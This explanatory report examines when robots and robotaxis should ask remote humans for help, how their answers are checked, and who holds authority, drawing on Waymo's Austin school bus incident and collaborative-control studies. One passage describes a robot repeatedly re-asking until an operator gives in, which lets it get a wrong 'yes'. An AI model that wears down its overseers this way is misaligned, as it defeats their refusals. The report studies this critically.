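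With the same trained model, higher reliability targets required much more of a person's attention. The model asked for help at 1.0% of steps with a target of 85%, 4.4% with a target of 90% and 13.3% with a target of 96%. It also stayed above its 95% target in a different grid with traffic cones and cars, where the guarantee no longer applied. This result is encouraging, although the types of errand were the same.

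KnowNo also cannot tell whether the robot can do what the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this by having the robot sample ten possible movements and predict how each would turn out. A vision-language model, which handles images and text, then compares the predicted outcomes with the instruction. It can also choose "none of the above". If one outcome remains in the set, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a question in words. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements by direct teleoperation.

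Suppose a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten candidate movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that picks the best match will tend to choose one of them, overlooking the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues first have the model list what the user might mean, which makes it less overconfident. Asking it to reason step by step instead often made it find ambiguity almost everywhere, so the robot asked for help nearly every time.

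In trials with a cup, people had to intervene in 6% of steps with Yuan and colleagues' method. The figure was 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its control software disagreed. Yuan and colleagues count a spoken or written question as a single step, which favours their method, but the 10% leaves out the time the person spent watching.

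### Trouble that the main software misses

Some robots use a single model to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement. These robots have no short list of plans to choose from, and their errors can build up as a hand drifts away from an object. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) adds a small separate program that tracks how uncertain such a model is as it produces each part of a movement, then decides whether the robot should continue or ask for help.

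One version of the model learned from recordings in which an expert had marked every step where the robot needed help. Another learned only from whether each attempt had succeeded, which takes much less work to label. A baseline used conformal prediction to set a fixed limit on the model's uncertainty, meant to miss at most 20% of the steps where help was needed. The table compares their results with the expert's markings, in conditions like those in training.

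| Monitor | Steps needing help that it caught | Its requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on marked steps | 78% | 80% |
| Trained on success or failure | 19% | 85% |
| Conformal limit | 82% | 32% |

The conformal limit met its target, but about two out of three requests were needless. The monitor trained on success or failure rarely made needless requests, but it missed four out of five steps where the robot needed help. Under the basic rule, which is better depends on how bad a missed request is compared with a needless one. A missed request may do little harm if a robot is lifting a toy carrot, as in these tests, and a great deal if it is carrying something hot.

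All three monitors rely on the main model's own uncertainty, so they are poorly suited to detecting mistakes the model makes without being uncertain. A person watching the robot could catch such a mistake, but having someone watch would remove most of the advantage of a robot that calls only when it needs help.

A test that only penalises robots for failing to ask for help when they need it will favour robots that ask about everything. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests software agents rather than robots, hides three to five gaps in each task. To avoid rewarding excessive questions, it scores both the share of gaps that the agent asks about and the share of its questions that are useful. An agent that found all four gaps in a task by asking 40 questions would score 100% on the first measure and 10% on the second. Training agents on the combined score improved both measures,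 and the agents also completed more tasks.

### When many agents share one person

Needless requests do more harm when other robots are waiting for the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang study this problem for software agents that lack a piece of information, such as a buyer's latest acceptable delivery date. In their mathematical model, an agent can search old records for the answer, work on other parts of its task, or send the person a question. The person is only sometimes available and answers at most one question at a time. Agents never act on a guess, and every answer is correct, so the model leaves out confident mistakes.

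An agent can keep searching after it has asked and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. If it has no other work left, it should search whenever the person is unavailable, as long as

q × (h + w/a) > s.

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, h is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of waiting, a is the chance that the person is available in a given period, and s is the cost of a search. Suppose h and w are both 1, a is 50% and s is 0.1. A successful search then saves 1 for the person's time and an average of 2 for waiting, or 3 in total, so searching is worthwhile while q is above about 3.3%. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer, so the agent eventually stops searching.

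In the model, an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works. In one example, adding one unit of other work raised the chance of getting an answer in time from 50% to 75%. Dexterity's proposed robot similarly asks about one item while picking up others. Being able to withdraw questions can also lead agents to ask more and still do better overall. Waymo's cars do something similar when they keep working on a problem after sending a request. A low number of requests is therefore not enough to show that a system uses people's time well.

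The model also shows that no score based on each task alone can always put the queue in the best order. In one example, task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer in the records, while task B's agent probably won't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first and let A's agent search, because a successful search will leave the person free to deal with C.

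Wang, Liu and Wang propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of simple rules such as always asking, or searching once and then asking.

They also tested the policy with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the policy cost 11% less on average than one in which each agent ignored the others, though the savings varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When the person was always available, at the same search cost, the two policies cost the same.

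## Who checks an instruction before the robot acts on it?

An instruction from a remote assistant can go wrong in several ways, but most methods for deciding when a robot should ask for help assume that the person's answer will be right. The instruction may come from an impostor, or from an employee with no authority to give it. It may arrive after the scene has changed, or the remote assistant may have misread the camera image. No single check catches all of these problems, so a careful design includes several, some before the robot moves and some while it is moving.

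### Authorised senders and permitted messages

The robot must first verify that a message comes from the assistance centre. The driverless-vehicle companies that replied to Senator Markey describe similar methods. According to Waymo's letter, its assistants log in with hardware-backed multi-factor authentication and work only on company devices, and the car and the centre verify each other's identity before exchanging data. May Mobility uses digital certificates for the same purpose. It also blocks expired commands, so an instruction cannot take effect later than intended. Tesla's operators cannot choose which car to connect to, because internal software assigns them one.

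These measures catch impostors, altered messages and old messages. They do nothing about an honest mistake by an authorised person.

The system can then check whether the sender, the vehicle and the current conditions permit that kind of message. At Waymo, each account opens only the tools its owner is certified to use, and assistants cannot access the system that enforces this. Interiano writes that Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither an employee nor an attacker could drive one from a distance. Tesla's cars accept direct control only from a standstill, after verifying the connection quality and the health of the car's systems, and they can withhold some functions in some situations.

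Permission checks catch commands that go beyond an assistant's training or that would be dangerous at the vehicle's current speed. They also limit how much harm a mistake can do. But when the car sends a yes-or-no question, both answers are permitted, so a permission check won't catch a wrong one.

### Trying the instruction out first

AT&T's proposed centre could test a repair in simulation before sending the instructions to the robot. The test can catch instructions that are physically impossible or have side effects nobody considered, such as the robot's arm hitting a cabinet on its way to a bolt. This method suits robots that can stand still while the test runs, which is easier at a cell tower than in a traffic lane.

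The simulation would not catch a misreading of the scene, however. If an assistant wrongly decides that a school bus has its warning lights off, the simulated bus will have its lights off too, and driving past it will look fine.

None of the seven companies' letters describes simulating an individual instruction before the vehicle acts on it. Waymo trains its assistants on recordings of real events, and May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations for training. Waymo also validates, with every software release, that its cars refuse unsafe paths as intended. This tests the on-board check rather than individual instructions. It can find a broken check before the software reaches the road, but only for the kinds of unsafe path that the testers included.

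### Asking a second person

A second person can catch the first person's slips, such as clicking the wrong button or overlooking a detail. Google's box-moving system could send an important request to several people and combine their answers. The letters to Senator Markey don't mention a second person approving ordinary answers before they take effect. At Motional, an assistant can pass a hard case to an on-site supervisor, and Tesla's team leads audit a random selection of cases afterwards.

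Adding a second reviewer costs time and wages, and the benefit depends on whether the two people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the first reviewer makes 100 errors, and the second has an error rate of 1%. If their errors are unrelated, the second reviewer misses about one of the 100. But suppose 30 of the errors come from a misleading image, and the second reviewer sees the same image and is fooled in the same way. The second reviewer then misses all 30, plus 1% of the other 70:

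30 + (70 × 0.01) = 30.7.

About 31 errors remain instead of one. Replacing the second reviewer with one who never makes an unrelated error would reduce this only to 30. Halving the number of misleading images, so that 15 errors have a shared cause, would reduce it to about 16.

Giving the second person different evidence probably helps more than finding a better second person. They could see another camera's view, the video from before the robot stopped, or the plain image without the software's labels. They should also not see the first person's answer. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman imagines a tired assistant whose call timer is running down while an AI tool indicates that everything is fine. A second assistant with the same timer and AI tool might well make the same decision.

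### What the robot's own sensors can check

The robot can also check an instruction just before it moves. Shi and colleagues describe on-board software that blocks steering inputs likely to cause a collision, lowers the speed limit when objects are close, and keeps the vehicle within its operating limits. If an assistant proposes a path, the car can compare it with the objects its sensors currently detect. This catches paths that run through an obstacle and advice that has become outdated since the assistant gave it, as when Waymo's car waited for a cyclist before taking a suggested route.

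The companies rely heavily on this kind of check in their assurances to Senator Markey.

| Company | What it told Senator Markey about unsafe advice |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck acts on a suggestion only if and when it can do so safely. |
| May Mobility | The vehicle must validate and approve every suggestion, and can reject, adjust or delay it. |
| Motional | The car evaluates its surroundings when it is about to move, and does not proceed if it detects a risk such as an object in its path. |
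| Nuro | The car overrides an assistant's input if it could create a safety risk. |
| Tesla | Remote commands work only within set limits, including limits on speed and acceleration. |
| Waymo | The car can reject suggestions, and refuses paths that are unsafe in current conditions. |
| Zoox | The car does not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. |

These assurances differ in what they cover. Waymo's and Motional's most specific statements are about paths, which a car can compare with what its sensors detect. Tesla's letter describes limits on commands but does not promise that the car will recognise bad advice. Zoox's promise is the broadest and the hardest to keep, because a car can reject guidance that conflicts with its actual surroundings only if it already perceives them accurately.

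The letters also give no figures for how often vehicles reject advice, and no results from tests in which assistants deliberately gave wrong answers. Motional reported that its assistants had never contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility treated that information as confidential. TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, examined Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025. Waymo's description of the audit covers training, working practices and whether the work counts as remote assistance, but does not mention a test of how the cars respond to a wrong answer.

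A check for obstacles can fail even when the sensors are working. Koopman gives two examples involving lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A Cruise taxi hit a city bus, apparently because software that relied on the cameras overruled the lidar. A Waymo car hit a utility pole because of a different software defect.

A deeper problem is that many requests are not about whether a path is clear. Koopman lists some of the things that remote assistants may have to decide, depending on the company:

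- what an unusual sign or traffic signal means
- what somebody directing traffic is gesturing
- whose turn it is at a one-lane bridge
- whether an object is a person or an optical effect
- whether it is safe to move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian

A car can measure whether it has room to get around a parked truck, but it has no comparable way to check a remote assistant's interpretation of a police officer's gesture. It asked for help because its own interpretation was unreliable, so it can't reliably test the answer against it. If the car rejects every answer that disagrees with its first interpretation, there is little point in asking, but if it accepts every answer, it has no check on the fact it asked about.

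### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin sent a query about a fact of this kind, concerning a school bus, and received a wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus heading west along East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo car, with nobody inside, was coming the other way on the undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

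The Waymo car sent its assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past, this time in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same.

The car had done the difficult part well by stopping and asking about the right thing. An authorised assistant's "No" could have passed every identity and permission check, since it is one of the two answers the question allows. An obstacle check may also have found nothing wrong, because the lane past the bus could be clear while the bus's signals were on. The NTSB has not said which on-board checks the car ran, or how confident its software was about the signals before the answer arrived.

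The question combined two questions, which made the answer harder to check. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If the car had sent these as separate questions, it could have compared each answer with its own evidence. When that evidence strongly indicates a school bus but leaves the state of the lights unclear, the car should treat an assistant's denial that there is a bus as suspect.

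The NTSB has also not explained why the assistant got it wrong. The assistant may have pressed the wrong button or had a poor view of the lights. Four drivers had already gone past the bus, which might have suggested that its signals were off. The right remedy depends on the cause, since a second reviewer would probably catch a wrong click but could easily be misled by the same view of the street. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so an answer may not come before 2027.

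*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances. It asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence, whether the information was out of date, and why the car followed the advice. The assistant's location makes the lack of a US licence a less likely explanation, because the Waymo assistants who need only a foreign licence work in the Philippines. A short transmission delay would not explain the mistake if the stop arms were out the whole time, as the NTSB's account suggests.

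The more important question is why the car followed the advice. If the path was free of obstacles, the case does not contradict Waymo's statement that its cars refuse unsafe paths, but it does show that refusing them is not enough to make bad advice harmless. A stop arm warns drivers that children may be about to cross, including children still hidden behind the bus. The warning has failed if the car doesn't respond until its sensors can detect a child in the road.

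### School buses without a wrong answer

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the January case, for a different reason. Waymo traces the problem to its software in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

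Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations connected with the defect and no collisions. As a reason to think the risk was limited, Waymo told the regulator that the collision-avoidance sensors remained "fully functional" while the cars drove past the buses. The risk may well have been limited, but this is also good evidence that a working collision check does not stop a car from breaking a rule meant to prevent collisions.

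The software update required the car to remain stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. That rule applies only if the software classifies the lights as flashing or the arm as out. If the software treated the remote assistant's "No" as final, that answer would have prevented the rule Waymo had just strengthened from applying.

Not all the incidents that followed the update, however, can be blamed on remote assistants. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the update, and the regulator has yet to determine their causes. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then continued while a student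 was crossing the street. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026.

Waymo also says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who commit more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin's school district. This could be true, but comparing total violations doesn't show it, because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

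### How much should one "No" count?

A car can treat a remote assistant's answer as evidence to combine with its own, instead of simply obeying or ignoring it. Suppose the car's software estimates a 70% chance that a bus's signals are on, and that assistants answer this question correctly 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. These numbers are invented because nobody has published the real ones.

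In 1,000 such stops, the signals are on in 700, and the assistants wrongly answer "No" in 2% of those, or 14. The signals are off in the other 300, and the assistants correctly answer "No" in 98% of those, or 294. The car therefore gets 308 answers of "No", and the share that are wrong is

14 / (14 + 294) ≈ 4.5%.

So even after a "No" from somebody who is nearly always right, there is about a one in 22 chance that the signals are on. With the costs used earlier to decide when to ask, $1,000 for a mistake and $5 for a delay, driving on has an expected cost of about $45, so the car should wait or ask again. The case for waiting is much stronger when a mistake could kill a child.

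The result depends heavily on what the car believed before it asked.

| Car's estimate that the signals are on, before asking | Chance that they are on after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 70% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 28% |
| 99% | 67% |

In the last row, the car should treat the assistant's answer as probably wrong. A car may have good reason to request help even when its confidence is 99%, but it should not then discard its own estimate, which is better evidence than the assistant's answer.

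This method needs good estimates of both numbers. Driving software can be overconfident, and a car that was wrongly 99% sure a parked bus's signals were on would wait behind it while traffic built up. The assistants' accuracy is also hard to estimate. A centre might measure 98% accuracy across all its requests, many of which are easy, while accuracy on partly hidden or sunlit signals is lower. If it is 90% for such cases, a "No" leaves a 21% chance that the signals are on, even when the car's initial estimate was 70%.

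If a second assistant's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, a second "No" would cut the chance that the signals are on from 4.5% to about 0.1%. But if 30% of the first assistant's errors come from a view that would also mislead the second, the chance only falls to about 1.5%. At the same costs as before, the car should go at 0.1% but not at 1.5%.

The two possible answers also need different amounts of checking. A wrong "Yes" makes the car wait longer than necessary, but a wrong "No" may lead it to drive past children getting on a bus. The car could reasonably act on a single "Yes" but require more evidence after a "No", such as a second opinion or a few more seconds of video. This would leave more cars standing in the road, which Waymo has reason to take seriously because its faulty feature was an attempt to stop its cars from getting in the way.

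### A red light in San Francisco

In January 2024, two years before the Austin case, a Waymo car waiting at a junction in San Francisco acted on a wrong instruction from a remote assistant. According to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, the car started to move forward while facing a red light. A moped rider lost control, fell and slid in front of the car, but neither the rider nor the moped touched it.

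Koopman attributes the car's movement to an incorrect command from a remote operator. The moped rider had a green light and was presumably reacting to the car entering the junction. Nobody reported an injury. The case is useful evidence because the operator's mistake appears to have endangered another road user, whereas in Austin no one had to react.

Checking that the junction is clear is a poor substitute for checking that the light is green, because a traffic light, like a stop arm, warns of dangers that may not be visible yet. A moped can reach an empty junction two seconds after the car sets off. A car that keeps tracking cross traffic may still brake in time, but it reacts late, and the other road user may swerve or fall before the car stops.

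A car could sometimes check the colour of a traffic light indirectly. If traffic on the crossing road is moving steadily, the car's own light is probably red. A map can show which lights belong to which lane, and a car that has watched a junction for a minute can learn the order in which the lights change. These clues won't always be available, but because they don't depend on the camera image that confused the car, they would be more useful than running the same software on that image again.

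### When an answer changes the check itself

Some answers from a remote assistant are dangerous because they change what the robot's on-board check looks for. In Shi and colleagues' example, an assistant's answer leads a car to ignore an object it has detected.

Suppose a car stops because it has detected something low and dark on the road, and the remote assistant decides it is a shadow. The software removes the object from its list of obstacles, then checks the path against that list and finds it clear. This check can't catch the assistant's mistake if the object is really a person lying in the road, because the person is no longer on the list and the car no longer treats them as an obstacle.

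Shi and colleagues recommend that the assistant keep watching. This relies on the person who made the mistake to notice it, though a closer view might help. The car could also cross slowly and reconsider the object as its sensors get a better view, or it could have a separate emergency brake that the assistant's answer does not affect. The brake would protect a person in the road, but it might also stop the car for the shadow, leaving it as stuck as before.

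A wrong answer can do more damage when many robots share it. One wrong label in the CoBots' shared database could send every robot to the wrong mug. If someone at Waymo marked the wrong region as having a power cut, the mistake could affect every car there, so an instruction like this deserves a stricter check than an answer to one car.

### Checking the outcome

After acting, a robot can compare what happened with what it expected, which works well for many physical tasks. A robot arm can use its force sensors to tell whether it is holding a box, however a remote assistant outlined it. If the gripper is empty, the robot can try again, and little harm has been done unless it dropped something fragile.

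Outcomes are a much weaker test when the instruction was about a rule or a danger that may never appear. The car in Austin passed the bus without hitting anyone, so a system that looked only for collisions would have recorded a success and might have used the assistant's answer as a training example.

The car can do better if it keeps checking the fact while it moves. As it approaches a bus, the stop arms take up more of the camera image, and the car's estimate should become more reliable. If the estimate rises sharply after a "No", the car can stop again and send a new request with the better image. This requires software that keeps the question open after a person has answered it.

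Later review can find mistakes that the car missed. All seven companies told Senator Markey that they keep records of remote assistance. Aurora starts recording when an assistant opens the software, and links each recording to that person. May Mobility adds its assistants' proposals to the vehicle's log and records their screens, but once a session ends, it does not keep the raw data they were sent. Koopman wants states to require auditable logs that identify the person involved in each interaction.

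To explain a mistake, a reviewer needs the assistant's name and answer, the image the assistant saw, the exact question, the car's estimate before and after the answer, and the result of each on-board check. The reviewer could then tell whether the assistant misread a good image, the image was misleading, or the car had strong evidence against the answer and failed to use it.

Random audits are unlikely to find rare mistakes. Suppose a centre gives 100,000 answers, ten of them dangerously wrong, and reviewers examine 1% of the answers at random. They have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the dangerous answers. They would do better to start with cases where the car's evidence contradicted the assistant's answer, or where the car's view of the scene changed after it set off.

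## Who has authority over the robot and its mission?

On-board checks can stop a robot from following a dangerous instruction, but they can't tell it whether the sender had any right to decide the matter. Somebody may have authority over one kind of decision and none over another, so it helps to separate five of them:

- movement, meaning how the robot steers, brakes or moves a limb from moment to moment
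- the choice of manoeuvre, such as whether to wait behind a parked truck or go around it
- exceptions to a rule, such as crossing a solid line to get past a crash
- changes to the mission, including the destination and when to give up
- stopping or switching off

The table divides authority over a robot in the way that authority over a taxi ride is divided. The passenger chooses the destination but can't authorise the driver to run a red light, and a police officer can close the road without having any say in the destination. The table is a suggested division rather than a standard, and real systems depart from it.

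| Who | Movement | Manoeuvre | Exception to a rule | Mission | Stop or switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Yes | Yes, and may refuse advice | Only those its software allows | No, but may report that it can't finish | Yes, to reduce danger |
| Remote assistant | Only in remote driving | Advises or approves | May approve some kinds | Only if the customer agrees | Yes |
| Fleet operator | No | Sets general limits | Decides which kinds assistants may approve | Accepts, assigns or cancels jobs | Yes, for the whole fleet |
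| Manufacturer | Only through software | Only through software | Builds in fixed limits | No | Can withdraw an unsafe model |
| Customer or owner | Only if the robot offers it | May state preferences | Only for their own house rules | Yes | Yes, once it is safe |
| Person on the spot | No | No, but the robot must avoid them | No, unless they are directing traffic | No | Yes, in an emergency |
| Emergency services | May direct it as they would a driver | Yes, at the scene | Yes, within their legal powers | May block or divert it | Yes |

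Almost everyone in the table is allowed to stop the robot, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a wrong movement. Far fewer people are allowed to change its mission.

Police have broad authority but poor means of exercising it. A remote assistant logs in over an authenticated connection, but an officer in the road must rely on hand signals, which a car may misread and an impostor can copy. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes a team of its most senior assistants, all in the United States, who respond to collisions and talk to police and passengers. This partly solves the problem, because an officer can explain an order to an assistant, who can turn it into guidance for the car.

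### Four pears ordered, two in stock

A technical fix can easily become a decision about the mission. In AT&T's shopping example, the shop has only two of the four pears the robot was sent to buy. Zavesky and colleagues class this as an error, as they do a faulty part on a cell tower, so the centre may respond with a stored solution that adds apples or mangoes.

A technician looking through the robot's camera might be able to help with the technical part of the problem by spotting another crate in the storeroom or ripe pears on a different shelf. But whether apples will do depends on what the pears are for. Someone packing school lunches may accept apples, but someone baking a pear tart won't, and may not want just two pears either. Staff at the centre couldn't settle this even with perfect images of the whole shop.

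The design could also hide the mistake. When robots suggest several solutions, a technician may pick the most efficient or the cheapest, and neither criterion measures what the customer wants. If the robot leaves with four pieces of fruit, the centre might record the error as resolved and offer the same substitution to the next customer.

One way to sort these decisions is to ask whether two customers with the same shopping list could reasonably want different answers. Both would want the robot to find the crate in the storeroom, so a technician can handle that. They might disagree about mangoes, so the customer should make that choice.

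The robot doesn't have to interrupt the customer every time, because the customer could give it a standing instruction, such as "no substitutes" or "apples are fine if they cost less". Zavesky and colleagues also suggest that another robot or a drone could bring a missing tool or part. It could likewise bring two pears from another shop. That would keep the order unchanged, but the customer might still care about the extra cost or delay.

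### The person commands

In the simplest arrangement, a person commands the robot. *Robot as Partner* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur) describes two versions of this. Under direct control, an operator drives the robot by hand while watching video. Under supervisory control, the operator divides the job into tasks and monitors the robot as it performs each one by itself.

Direct control can work even when the robot has completely misunderstood its surroundings, and it makes it fairly clear whose decision the robot was carrying out. But its performance is limited by the operator's skill and view of the scene. Supervisory control demands less skill, but the operator has to notice when the robot isn't suited to a task. A robot that has no way to request help can only stop or continue badly.

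### The person advises and the robot decides

Suppose a robot's range sensors disagree about whether something is in the way. Without help, the robot can wait (perhaps forever), take a possibly unnecessary detour, or drive on and risk damage. Fong and colleagues developed collaborative control to give it another choice, which is to send a camera image to a person and ask whether it can drive through. The person may see that it is safe.

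The person's answer is one input to the robot's decision. The robot keeps a profile of the user's expertise and accuracy, and can either accept an answer without checking it or weigh it against other evidence. Each question the robot asks has a priority and an expiry time. If nobody responds, the robot may start to act more independently, so a person who is too busy to answer can lose authority.

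In a test described in *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003), one operator used two robots to guard a room. A robot detected movement, sent an image and asked whether it showed an intruder, adding that it would follow the person if the answer was yes. Fong and colleagues suggest that, without an answer, the robot might sensibly follow the person anyway until somebody told it to stop. This could be reasonable for a guard robot, but a car waiting beside a school bus should treat silence as a "no". Designers therefore need to decide, for each type of question, what the robot should do if nobody answers.

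In an outdoor test, both robots asked the operator what to do when they reached their safety limits. Fong and colleagues point out that a person may want to exceed a normal limit when losing the robot is acceptable, as on some military missions. However, the person answering the robot may not have the authority to accept that loss. An assistant might judge correctly that a slope is risky but still have no right to risk the owner's robot on it.

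Fong and colleagues then observed and interviewed eight volunteers as they used a handheld computer to explore a cluttered laboratory with a robot. They did not measure performance or compare collaborative control with another method, so the study is better evidence of how people behave under collaborative control than of how well it works.

A light on the screen flashed when the robot had a question. The volunteers had to stop driving to read and answer it, and some ignored questions for long periods when the driving was difficult. Two volunteers noticed that the robot asked "Can I drive through?" whenever it was in a tight space. They learned to steer it up to a doorway, wait for the question and answer yes. The other six never discovered this and couldn't get the robot through narrow gaps. In principle the robot still made the decision, but the two volunteers were using their answer as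 a command.

Another volunteer felt pressured by the robot, saying that if it didn't like an answer, it would ask "again and again until you give in". Fong and colleagues explain that they had not designed the robot to be stubborn, and that its safeguards were only meant to keep it from harm. The person answering could still feel the same pressure.

Repeated questions could cause similar trouble at an assistance centre, even if nobody gives in. Suppose a robot asks whether it may go, the right answer is no, and each assistant has an independent 2% chance of wrongly saying yes. If the robot keeps asking until it gets a yes, the chance that it gets one within five attempts is

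1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

The centre should therefore link repeated questions so that each assistant can see colleagues' earlier refusals, or make those refusals binding until the scene changes.

Novice volunteers found that the questions helped them understand the robot's problems. Experts tired of answering, although they said the questions kept them involved. Fong and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers find it harder to reproduce a failure and test a fix when the division of control varies with the person and the situation.

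### Either may take over

In a mixed-initiative system, both the operator and the robot's software can take control or hand it over. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) compares this with human initiative, in which only the operator can switch between driving with a joypad and letting the robot navigate.

Their switching software calculates how fast the robot should be approaching its goal under ideal conditions. It compares this with the robot's actual speed to get an error, e, then smooths the error over time:

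new average = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × old average.

Each new reading makes up 6% of the average, so a brief pause barely changes it. When the average reaches about 0.07 metres per second, the software switches control from the person to the robot, or vice versa. Chiou and colleagues chose these values to match when operators in an earlier experiment had decided to switch. If the robot stops and the error stays at its maximum of 0.1, the average takes about 20 readings to reach the threshold. The software does not switch while the robot is reversing, because the driver is probably backing out of a tight space.

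In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. Artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser scanner in one area. In another area, the operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects, and Chiou and colleagues told them to put this task ahead of driving. In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search three areas of a university building for hazard signs and toys representing disaster victims, with a meerkat for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one.

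| Experiment and arrangement | Average time (seconds) | Reported workload (out of 100) | Switches per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: only the person switches | 419 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulation: only the software switches | 392 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulation: either switches | 374 | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Real robot: joypad only | 366 | 38.9 | none |
| Real robot: only the person switches | 328 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
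| Real robot: either switches | 350 | 29.9 | 15.1 |

Mixed initiative was fastest in the simulation, but practice may have contributed, because the same people had tested human initiative seven months earlier. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, so it may have helped mainly by reassuring participants, most of whom said they trusted it to take over if they neglected the robot.

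The experiment with the real robot varied the order of the arrangements, so practice is a less likely explanation for its results. Human initiative was clearly faster than the joypad alone. Mixed initiative came between them, but with only 12 participants its time was not statistically distinguishable from either.

Chiou and colleagues think that conflict over control between the operator and the software slowed people down. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software detected that the robot was no longer approaching the centre of the room, classed this as a problem and took over. The operator then took control back, and control could keep switching between them. Trials in which the software switched control more often tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.68. This is consistent with their explanation, but the software may also have taken over more often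 from people who were already struggling.

The conflict over movement began as a disagreement about the mission. The operator had decided to inspect a sign, while the software still had the centre of the room as its goal. A more accurate measure of the robot's speed would not have helped. Chiou and colleagues propose software that predicts the operator's new goal and gives its reasons for requesting a switch in control. They also suggest a form of negotiation in which an operator could refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre and the software could override a refusal in an emergency. A button for changing the goal might solve much of the problem more simply, provided that busy operators remembered to press it.

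Software that can take over would still be valuable if the connection failed or the operator fell ill, but neither experiment tested this.

### Advice at Waymo, direct control at Tesla

Waymo's remote assistance, as the company describes it, closely resembles collaborative control because the car makes the final decision. Tesla's usually works in a similar way, but as a last resort Tesla also lets a person take command at up to 10 miles per hour. According to Tesla's letter, the car's driving system must first grant the operator access.

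The letter is inconsistent about when direct control can begin. One answer allows it at two miles per hour or less, while another requires the car to be stationary. The letter also doesn't explain what happens if the driving system is too impaired to grant access, which might be when somebody needs to move the car.

Tesla allows direct control so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or the emergency services. Companies that rule out direct control accept that wait. At Motional, if a remote assistant can't solve the problem, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it. Ruling out direct control also means that an attacker has no remote controls to take over. Senator Edward J. Markey's office finds Tesla's refusal to disclose how often its staff intervene especially worrying because they can drive the cars.

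Waymo's closest equivalent is its tool for prompting a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving, but it doesn't say in its letter whether the car can refuse this particular prompt. If it can't, the prompt is much closer to a command than to advice.

Philip Koopman thinks the distinction between remote driving and remote assistance diverts attention from safety. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are safe together. The school bus case in Austin partly supports him. The assistant never touched the car's controls, but the car illegally passed the bus after the assistant gave a one-word answer.

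The distinction is still useful if applied to each decision separately. In Austin, the car controlled its own movement and could have braked without waiting for a person if a child had stepped out. But the remote assistant's answer appears to have determined whether the school bus rule applied. So Waymo can be right that its staff don't drive the cars, while Koopman is right that they can determine what the cars do.

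### What can a resident refuse?

In a home, a remote worker can see private rooms and handle personal belongings, so residents need to be able to refuse remote help. 1X reserves scheduled sessions with an employee for complex tasks that its humanoid robot hasn't learned, according to the robot's order page, *NEO*. BGR reports that these sessions happen only at the owner's request.

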